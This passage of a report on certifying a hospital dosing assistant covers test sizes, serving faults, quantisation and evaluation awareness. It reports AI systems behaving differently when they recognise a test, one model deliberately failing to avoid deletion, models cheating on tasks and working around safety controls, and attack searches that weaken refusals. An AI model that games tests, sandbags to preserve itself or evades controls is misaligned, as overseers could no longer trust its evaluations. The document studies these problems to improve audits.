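The hospital's claim is therefore close to the limit of what people can check by hand. It is also much stricter than the rates in the language-model studies above, which are mostly between 1% and 60%. A "yes" in the table applies only to ordinary use of a fixed configuration, and only if the test questions are independent and match what nurses ask.

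The hospital sends 30,000 requests in 15 days, so there are enough real questions to model the test on. Real questions are harder to collect for rare groups of patients. To show that the assistant also meets the limit for patients with failing kidneys, the auditor would need 29,956 questions about them, which would take the hospital about two years to produce. The auditor would have to write most of them, then persuade the hospital's pharmacists that they resemble the real ones.

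## Testing whether behaviour survives a change of chips, model version or model design

Once the hospital assistant has passed its test on one chip family, the developer will want to run it on the other. Repeating the full test would take the pharmacists another 1,000 hours, so the developer might suggest putting a few hundred questions to both configurations and reporting that there was no significant difference. Many claims that two models are equivalent rest on evidence like this, which is very weak.

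### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Suppose the auditor asks each configuration 200 questions and counts the answers that leave out a necessary warning. The first configuration leaves it out twice and the second four times. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but the second configuration may still be twice as likely to leave out the warning. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so if auditors treated the lack of one as proof that nothing had changed, testing less would make a system easier to certify. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes the same point about medical trials, where cutting the number of patients doesn't make two treatments more alike.

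Medical researchers get around this by reversing the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority test, they start from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least a fixed margin, and need enough evidence to reject it. An auditor who borrows the method has to choose three numbers before testing:

- the margin *m*, the smallest increase in the failure rate that would be unacceptable;
- the error rate, which is the chance of passing a configuration that is worse by exactly *m* (5% here);
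- the power, which is the chance of passing a configuration that is no worse at all (80% here).

If the original fails at rate *p*, each configuration has to answer about this many questions:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The term 2*p*(1 − *p*) reflects how much the gap between the two failure rates varies by chance. Halving the margin makes the test four times as long because the margin is squared.

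Suppose the assistant leaves out a necessary warning in 1% of answers, and the hospital would accept any rate below 1.5%. The margin is then 0.5 percentage points, and the formula gives about 4,900 questions per configuration. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two configurations' rates and passes the new one only if the whole interval lies below 0.5 percentage points.

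For dangerous doses, with a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of the same size, the formula gives about 124,000 questions per configuration. Even that many questions would produce only about 12 dangerous answers from each configuration, and the margin would allow the rate to nearly double.

The hospital's claim doesn't allow that. If the tested assistant's true rate is 1 in 20,000, the margin can't be more than another 1 in 20,000, and each configuration would need about 247,000 questions. Testing only the new configuration, against the limit itself, takes fewer questions. The zero-failure rule needs 29,956, but an assistant this good would pass only 22% of the time. A plan that allows up to 12 dangerous answers in about 194,400 questions would pass it 82% of the time. Comparisons are more useful for frequent errors, such as missing warnings, which can show fairly quickly that a change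 has broken something.

### Choosing the margin, and reusing the questions

The usual margins in medical trials are far too wide for this purpose. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among 58 trials that set the margin as a difference between two proportions. The tightest was half a point, fifty times the hospital's entire limit. EMA, the European medicines regulator, says no single rule can set the margin and that researchers must justify it on clinical and statistical grounds. It also expects a stricter error rate of 2.5%, which would raise the number of questions needed from 4,900 to about 6,200.

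A margin chosen after seeing the results proves much less. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins of this kind, but only to show which effects the data rule out, and does not call them proof of equivalence. It also warns that changes too small for the test to catch could add up over repeated revisions. If the hospital compared each of ten harness updates only with the version before it, and allowed an increase of half a percentage point each time, the rate of missing warnings could rise from 1% to nearly 6% without any update exceeding its margin. Every update should therefore be compared with the configuration that was originally certified.

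The auditor can use far fewer questions by asking both configurations the same ones. The share of questions on which exactly one of the two fails then replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. If that share is 0.5%, the missing-warnings test needs about 1,240 questions instead of 4,900.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used this paired method on 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in the overall score. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, yet in 128 of those the models had got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. (Singh's recommended test sizes are somewhat too small. They give 80% power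 for a one-sided test, but only about 60% for the two-sided test the paper proposes, which needs about 39% more questions.)

### Chips and serving software

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and says it holds all three to strict equivalence standards. Three faults still got through in August and September 2025, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains in unusual detail how.

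On 5 August, the company's systems began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unexpectedly increased the misrouting. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Users sent to a wrong server once were likely to be sent back to it, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

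The share peaked at 0.18% for customers who reached the model through Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% for those who used Google's. An auditor who sent 30,000 questions through Google's service would probably never have seen the fault.

The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

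The third fault also affected TPUs and was much harder to find. The model calculated its token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, and with some batch sizes and model setups it could return completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

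This is the kind of fault the hospital should worry about most. If "5 mg" is the top-scoring token and the software drops it, the assistant writes "50 mg", even with random sampling switched off. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It didn't publish a rate for either TPU fault.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. Its evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service.

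Even a small share of misrouted requests could break the hospital's limit. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose once in 20,000 requests on the right servers and once in 100 on the wrong ones. The overall rate would be about 1 in 7,700 if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about 1 in 610 if 16% were. An auditor who tested only correctly configured servers would measure the 1 in 20,000 rate, so auditors should send test questions through the same routing system as the nurses' questions.

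Changing the program that serves a model can also change its behaviour. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on the same type of chip with six serving programs, keeping the weights and settings fixed. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems with the reference program and 61.9% with another. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training varied by 8.9 points. A larger model's scores on the same problems varied by less than 0.1 points. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings, which an operator can correct, and partly to numerical drift. *Token Arena* (2026) found a 4.8-point spread in quality among 19 commercial services offering the same open model.

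Batch size seems to matter less. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) estimated, after manual review, that batch size changed the model's behaviour in about 0.16% of cases in one study.

### Fewer bits per number

Most research on quantisation and safety measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The hospital has a different problem, but refusals are easier to count than dangerous doses, and they show whether safety training survives compression.

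*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of a model with about a billion weights. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points, but a developer who checked only quality would have approved it because its score on a standard measure of text quality rose by 8 points. Two language models judged the answers and agreed about all nine cases, but no human checked them.

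Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tried to find out why studies like this disagree about the direction of the effect. Kaya made 4-bit copies of three small models and found three different results:

- When Kaya forced the first few words of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 24% of requests, up from 18%.
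- The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35% of a set of manipulative prompts, down from 45%. It wasn't simply safer, since it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style.
- The copy of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would push a given model in the same direction by adding random errors to the weights, matched in size to the real rounding errors. Across six random versions, the average effect was close to zero for both models that had shifted. Reversing the real rounding errors seemed to reverse the effect, and doubling them increased it. Neither model shifted when a different program made the 4-bit copy. The result therefore depends on exactly how a particular program rounds a particular model.

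This makes it hard to predict the effect without testing. Kaya also halved Llama's rounding errors, which left a standard measure of its predictions almost unchanged, but the model still complied 5.8 points less often. None of the 8-bit copies showed a significant shift once Kaya allowed for the number of tests, although the verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the forced-reply test. A few changed answers are therefore poor evidence of a change in the overall rate. These were small models, and Kaya was the only person labelling answers by hand.

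Operators can also compress the model's working memory, called the KV cache, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that at 4 bits, the model Mistral-7B complied with a fifth of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. It also started refusing others, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 73% to 13%.

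### New versions and fine-tuning

Newer versions of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, may not always be safer than the ones they replace. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find prompts that would get harmful answers out of four successive generations.

| Generation | Attacks that worked | Range or spread over three runs |
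|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | standard deviation of 3.7 points |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 9.7% to 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 32.9% to 35.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 7.5% to 14.8% |

All three Gemma 3 runs were worse than every run for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, even a perfect separation between two models can't be statistically significant. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them are as extreme as the one Mitra observed, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.10. The first version of the paper gave values of about 0.03, which Mitra has withdrawn as a software error. A *p*-value of about 0.03 would have been possible with four runs per model.

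There are other reasons for caution. The four models differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to handle images, so Mitra can't say what caused the increase. The harmfulness labels also came from a language model. A larger model rechecked 46 answers labelled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

The most useful finding for an auditor is that old tests can make a new model look safer than it is. When Mitra ran attacks developed against the other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% produced harmful answers, compared with 33.7% of attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A developer who reran attacks saved from the previous version would have seen a low rate and concluded that the model was fairly safe. The types of failure also changed between generations. Cybercrime attacks worked 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4, but misinformation attacks still worked about half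 the time on Gemma 4.

After a hospital assistant moves to a new model, it could likewise stop confusing one pair of drugs and start confusing another. The auditor needs new questions as well as the old ones, particularly if some of the old ones were chosen because the previous model got them wrong, since almost any other model would score better on those.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, calls for the same care. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were ordinary and harmless. A developer who fine-tunes the assistant on the hospital's own drug list changes its weights and can't assume that the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

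### The harness

The time and tools a model gets can affect its results as much as a new version does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cyberattack exercises by the UK AI Security Institute in which giving a model ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score did not show the most the model could do.

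OpenAI recommends different harnesses for different claims. An evaluator testing whether a model could carry out an attack should use the best harness a capable attacker would have. An evaluator comparing two models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set chosen in advance. OpenAI leaves open how to test for misaligned behaviour, and notes that a harness built for longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for.

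The hospital's claim is about ordinary use, so the auditor should test the harness the nurses will use, including its limit of ten database searches. Raising the limit to a hundred might help the assistant find the right dose, but would also give it more chances to pick up an entry for the wrong drug.

Small changes can do damage that a developer's own tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which users noticed and disliked. It then tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the tool forgetful. It also added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from that instruction, but engineers ran a broader set of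 tests after complaints, and one test showed a 3% drop.

An auditor who tested the models through Anthropic's ordinary programming interface would have found nothing wrong, because none of the changes affected it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that users had complained for weeks before the company published its explanation. At the hospital, a model told to be brief might leave out the sentence telling the nurse to halve the dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

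### A different model design

The evidence so far suggests that safety results carry over poorly from one model family to another. Kaya's 4-bit copies shifted in opposite directions. With a 4-bit working memory, Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, while Mistral-7B complied with 20%. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures across the 51 combinations of model and format. Every pair moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. An auditor who finds that good quality scores go with good safety scores in one family may therefore find the opposite in the next.

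All these models are transformers. I know of no comparable evidence on whether a safety result for a transformer holds for a model with a fundamentally different design, and there are reasons to doubt it. A transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context, whereas a state-space model, one of the main alternatives, compresses what it has read into a running summary of fixed size. If the nurse mentions kidney failure at the start of a long conversation, that detail might drop out of the summary before she asks about the dose. A test of short questions would not reveal this problem.

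Some test methods also depend on the model's design. Kaya's forced opening works because the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in and revise many tokens at once, so an auditor would need another way to test how firmly they refuse.

The claim itself does carry over. The definition of a dangerous dose, the mix of questions and the pharmacists' grading rules don't depend on how the assistant works inside. An auditor can use them to test any design, but has to run the test again for each one.

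### Whether agreement between models counts as confirmation

A developer might try to avoid some of this testing by asking several models the same question. If the old assistant, its successor and a competitor's model all recommend 5 mg, the answer seems safer than if only one does. How much safer depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program shows how wrong it can be to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote the versions separately, and each had passed 200 tests beforehand. Most were very reliable. On a million inputs, six never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, because different programmers had found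 the same parts of the problem hard.

Language models have more in common than those students' programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs were different.

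Suppose the hospital assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1 in 200 requests before any checking, and a second model reviews every answer. In trials with invented mistakes, the reviewer misses 1% of them. If it missed the assistant's real mistakes at the same rate, 1 in 20,000 requests would end in a dangerous dose. But if both models learned from the same outdated dosing guide, the reviewer might miss 30% of the real mistakes, and the rate would be about 1 in 670. So the auditor has to test the reviewer on mistakes the assistant actually made.

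Agreement between two runs of the same model is even weaker evidence. Singh had a language model extract data from published papers in two separate sessions, with neither able to see the other's work, and was careful not to call their agreement independent. Agreement between a quantised copy and its original has much the same weakness, because the copy inherited nearly everything from the original.

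Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models recommend different doses, at least one is probably wrong, and a pharmacist should check. The hospital could use a second model this way without assuming that the models' errors are independent.

### How much to test again

Two tests cover most changes. The first, a screen, compares how often the new and certified configurations omit warnings, and needs at most about 4,900 questions. It can be used to block a bad update but not to extend the certificate, because its half-point margin is much wider than the limit for dangerous doses. To extend the certificate, the new configuration has to pass the second test, the full set of 29,956 questions, without giving a dangerous answer.

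Sixty full tests a year would take 60,000 hours of pharmacists' time. Computing time is a much smaller problem. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the developer's complete check for companies hosting its models takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

The auditor can cut the human work by reusing questions. If the pharmacists have already judged the certified configuration's answers, a program can compare the drug, dose, route and timing in each new answer with the old one, and send the pharmacists only the answers that differ or that it can't read. If 3% of the answers differ, the pharmacists have about 900 to judge, which takes 30 hours instead of 1,000. This works for new chips and quantised copies because the weights come from a model that wasn't trained on the questions. It is riskier for a successor or a fine-tuned model, because the developer may have trained it on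 the questions. The developer also shouldn't make ten quantised copies and submit whichever one passes.

The hospital could save more by grouping its ten harness updates into three or four releases a year. The table lists the minimum retesting that seems defensible for each kind of change.

| Change | Likely effect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Another server with the same chips, software and weights | None, if the internal values match bit for bit | Compare hashes |
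| New chip family or serving software | Usually small, but rare faults can be serious and depend on load | Screen, then the full test through the live service at busy times; old questions are acceptable |
| 8-bit weights | Many answers change, with little overall shift in refusals so far | Screen, then the full test; old questions are acceptable |
| 4-bit weights or a compressed working memory | Unpredictable in size and direction | As for 8-bit weights, plus a direct test of refusals |
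| Fine-tuning or a new model version | Old failures may disappear and new ones appear | Full test with new questions, and a new search for attacks |
| New instructions, tools or budget | Anything from nothing to a large change | Screen for every edit; full test for every release |
| New model design | Unknown | As for a new version, plus long conversations and a check that each test method still works |

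## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. Approval tests took place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The software read the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these readings matched test conditions, it ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

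Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed the problem. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year and admitted the deception only after regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

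European law already banned such "defeat devices", but the ban hadn't helped much while approval depended on a test that software could recognise. The EU had been planning a road test before the scandal, and since September 2017 new types of car have had to pass one as well as the laboratory test. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but the EU later tightened this allowance. Manufacturers also have to tell the approval authority about software that changes how the emissions controls work. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

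### From the test to the ward

An auditor who tests the hospital assistant assumes that it will treat a nurse's question as it treated the same question in the test. Suppose the model can sometimes tell the two apart. It recognises a share *r* of the test questions as tests, and mistakes a share *s* of real questions for tests. It gives a dangerous dose at rate *p*ₜ when it believes it is in a test, and at rate *p*ₙ when it doesn't. If the questions are otherwise alike, then

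measured rate − real rate = (*r* − *s*) × (*p*ₜ − *p*ₙ)

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose in answer to 1 in 5,000 ordinary questions, twice the limit, but to only 1 in 50,000 when it recognises a test, perhaps because it then checks the drug database twice. It never suspects a test on the ward. The table shows how it would do in the auditor's test of 29,956 questions, which it passes if it gives no dangerous answer.

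| Test questions recognised | Average measured rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 1 in 9,100 | 4% |
| 80% | 1 in 17,900 | 19% |
| 96% | 1 in 36,800 | 44% |
| All | 1 in 50,000 | 55% |

Asking more questions wouldn't remove this bias. If the model recognised 80% of them as test questions, a longer test would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, 1 in 17,900.

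The bias is zero if either bracket in the formula is zero. This happens when the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or when it suspects a test as often on the ward as it does during testing. An auditor therefore needs evidence about both recognition and its effect on behaviour, but most published figures cover only recognition.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the possibility. In one pre-release alignment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Alignment tests often put a model in a strange or tempting situation,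 so the figure could be much lower for ordinary questions, such as those about paracetamol.

Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. Cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores 6 or more, which means the model's awareness of being tested seems connected to a concrete choice it made. The equivalent figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that the system card doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't use the 43% to correct anything.

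Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested can also miss many cases in which it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who relied on disclosure would have concluded that awareness was falling. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

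Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activity pointed along it. Given one real conversation and one test question, the best version of this probe identified the test question more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The real conversations and test questions also differed in subject and style, so the probe may partly have been detecting those differences.

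The same models hardly ever mentioned being tested. A judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers the lowest score, meaning no sign of awareness. The models were also barely more likely to voice suspicion on the prompts that looked most test-like internally than on other prompts, so checking what a model says can't replace checking its internals, or the reverse. Heidari and colleagues also found the internal distinction in models that had finished only the first stage of training, before they were taught to act as assistants. A language model therefore seems to learn to detect tests from ordinary training, without anyone writing a detector as Volkswagen's engineers did.

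### Noticing a test and acting on it

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at another.

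In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

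A hospital test could go wrong in the same way. If the assistant assumed a dosing question was testing its helpfulness, it might name a dose when it should have asked about the patient's kidney function. The measured rate of dangerous doses would then be higher than the rate on the ward, and the auditor might reject an assistant that was safe there.

In at least one newer model, a hint about testing greatly improved behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't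 clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Other experiments suppress recognition instead of raising it, by finding an internal pattern linked to awareness and subtracting it while the model works. Researchers call this steering. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says that removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and injecting it made such behaviour rarer. He also describes Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing a pattern for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. For a later Claude model, Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Steering with random patterns had much smaller effects, so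 the increase probably wasn't just damage from tampering with the model. Even so, the steered model misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4.5 did without steering.

A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may lead a developer to apply fewer safeguards. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The hospital assistant would have more to gain from looking careful than from looking incompetent. But if its developer bought the underlying model from another company, that company's ability tests could still be vulnerable to sandbagging.

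Without measurements of how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, even experts can't agree on why a model improved. After Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AI Security Institute exercise in July 2026, newer models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test caused the improvement.

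### What an auditor can do about it

The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a way to simulate a new model's deployment using recent real conversations with identifying details removed. Outside auditors rarely have such data, so OpenAI has also tried public conversations. It had five of its models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its estimates from real use. OpenAI warns that old public conversations may not reveal the failures people encounter today, because the way people use AI has changed.

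To protect patients, the hospital's auditor planned to test the system on invented people with similar illnesses. But invented patients tend to have round weights, tidy histories and no irrelevant details, which could help the system recognise the test. A simulated drug database that always responds instantly could do the same.

An auditor also can't easily confirm that a model has mistaken a disguised test for real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking a measure of test awareness requires data from deployment, whether the measure relies on behaviour, internal probes or written reasoning. Ivanov says one set of his tests was indistinguishable from production data, but a more capable model might notice differences that he and his models didn't.

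Monitoring a model in real use removes the need to disguise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, and found no deliberate underperformance. The 0.01% figure happens to equal the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000, but it covers every kind of work and counts only what the monitors noticed.

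Waiting for real use to reveal dangerous doses would put patients at risk. The hospital could instead run the assistant silently for 15 days. Nurses would keep using their current system, while each question they asked also went to all four configurations. Pharmacists would judge the hidden answers. This is the closest a hospital can come to testing under real conditions. The questions would contain no more signs of a test than they would after launch, so *r* and *s* would be equal. The main gap is in follow-up questions, because the nurses would be responding to another system's answers. Monitoring can cover those once the assistant goes live.

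An auditor with access to the model's internals could use a probe to flag test questions that look artificial, then replace them. Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that the probe would catch some of these questions but far from all, and a low probe score wouldn't prove that the model had failed to recognise the test.

Auditors can test how much recognition affects behaviour by changing how often the assistant recognises a test. Adding a line that announces the test takes very little effort and no special access, but the result can be badly misleading if the assistant already recognises most tests. Suppose it leaves out a necessary warning in 2% of ordinary answers and 1% of recognised tests, and already recognises 96% of the test questions. The announcement would lower the measured rate only from 1.04% to 1%, and the auditor would conclude that recognition hardly matters. On the ward,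 the rate would be 2%, above the 1.5% the hospital was willing to accept.

In that case, suppressing recognition would reveal more. If suppression worked completely and changed nothing else, the rate in the test would rise to 2%. But steering may suppress only part of the awareness, and strong steering can damage the model's other abilities, so the auditor also needs to steer with random patterns of the same strength and compare the results. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer that rents its model from another company may be unable to provide.

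### Does awareness void the result?

Some people think the worry is overstated. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that comments about being tested rose by about 30% over Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused more often and worded its refusals differently. Clear cases appeared mostly in the most extreme scenarios, where a person might well ask whether the request was a joke. On this view, the remedy is to write better tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that awareness of being tested increased significantly but has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

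Ivanov goes further and would accept models that always expect a test, as long as they can't distinguish tests from real use. In the formula, that makes *r* equal to *s*, so the estimate is correct. But a model that mistakes real use for a test can still be dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A hospital assistant that mistook its ward for a simulation might be less careful about a dose.

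Apollo Research (2026) takes the opposite view, that awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations" and will become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Developers partly agree. OpenAI says awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

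Declining to assess a model is reasonable when the question is whether it would deceive its developers, because a deceptive model has a strong reason to behave well in a test. Declining is harder to justify for the hospital's claim, because an assistant that has learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug can't correct it just by noticing a test, although it might look the drug up when it otherwise wouldn't have. Recognising a test matters more for things the assistant can choose to do, such as checking the database, adding a warning or admitting that it doesn't know.

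Bad results are also more trustworthy than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. The hospital's auditor should count every dangerous dose, including those the assistant gave in answer to questions it recognised as tests. If the assistant gives none, the auditor should still ask for the silent trial before signing the certificate.

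## Evidence that does not rest on sampling: proofs, guards and interpretability

Even a silent trial covers only the questions nurses ask during those 15 days. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including ones nobody has thought of, and it holds whether or not the model recognises tests. Nobody appears to have proved anything like the hospital's claim for a large language model. It is much easier to prove something about a small program that checks the model's answers, and that proof can stay valid when the model changes.

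### Proving a rule for every input

A typical proof about a neural network establishes that every input in one set produces an output in another set. For a network that reads road signs, the input set might contain every picture that differs slightly from a certain photo of a stop sign, which is far too many pictures to test one by one. The output set would contain every output that gives "stop" the highest score. A zero-knowledge proof establishes only which calculation ran, not whether the result is safe.

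The best tools use bound propagation, which works out the range of values each part of the network can take. Consider a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

*a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*)

Its output is *y* = *a* + *b*, and the developer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so *y* can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for *a* and *b* both being 1 at once, when at least one of them is always 0.

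The tool can fix this by branching, which means splitting the inputs into cases. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

Real networks have many neurons like these, and splitting on each one can double the number of cases. Splitting on thirty could produce over a billion cases, so a good tool needs tight bounds and few splits.

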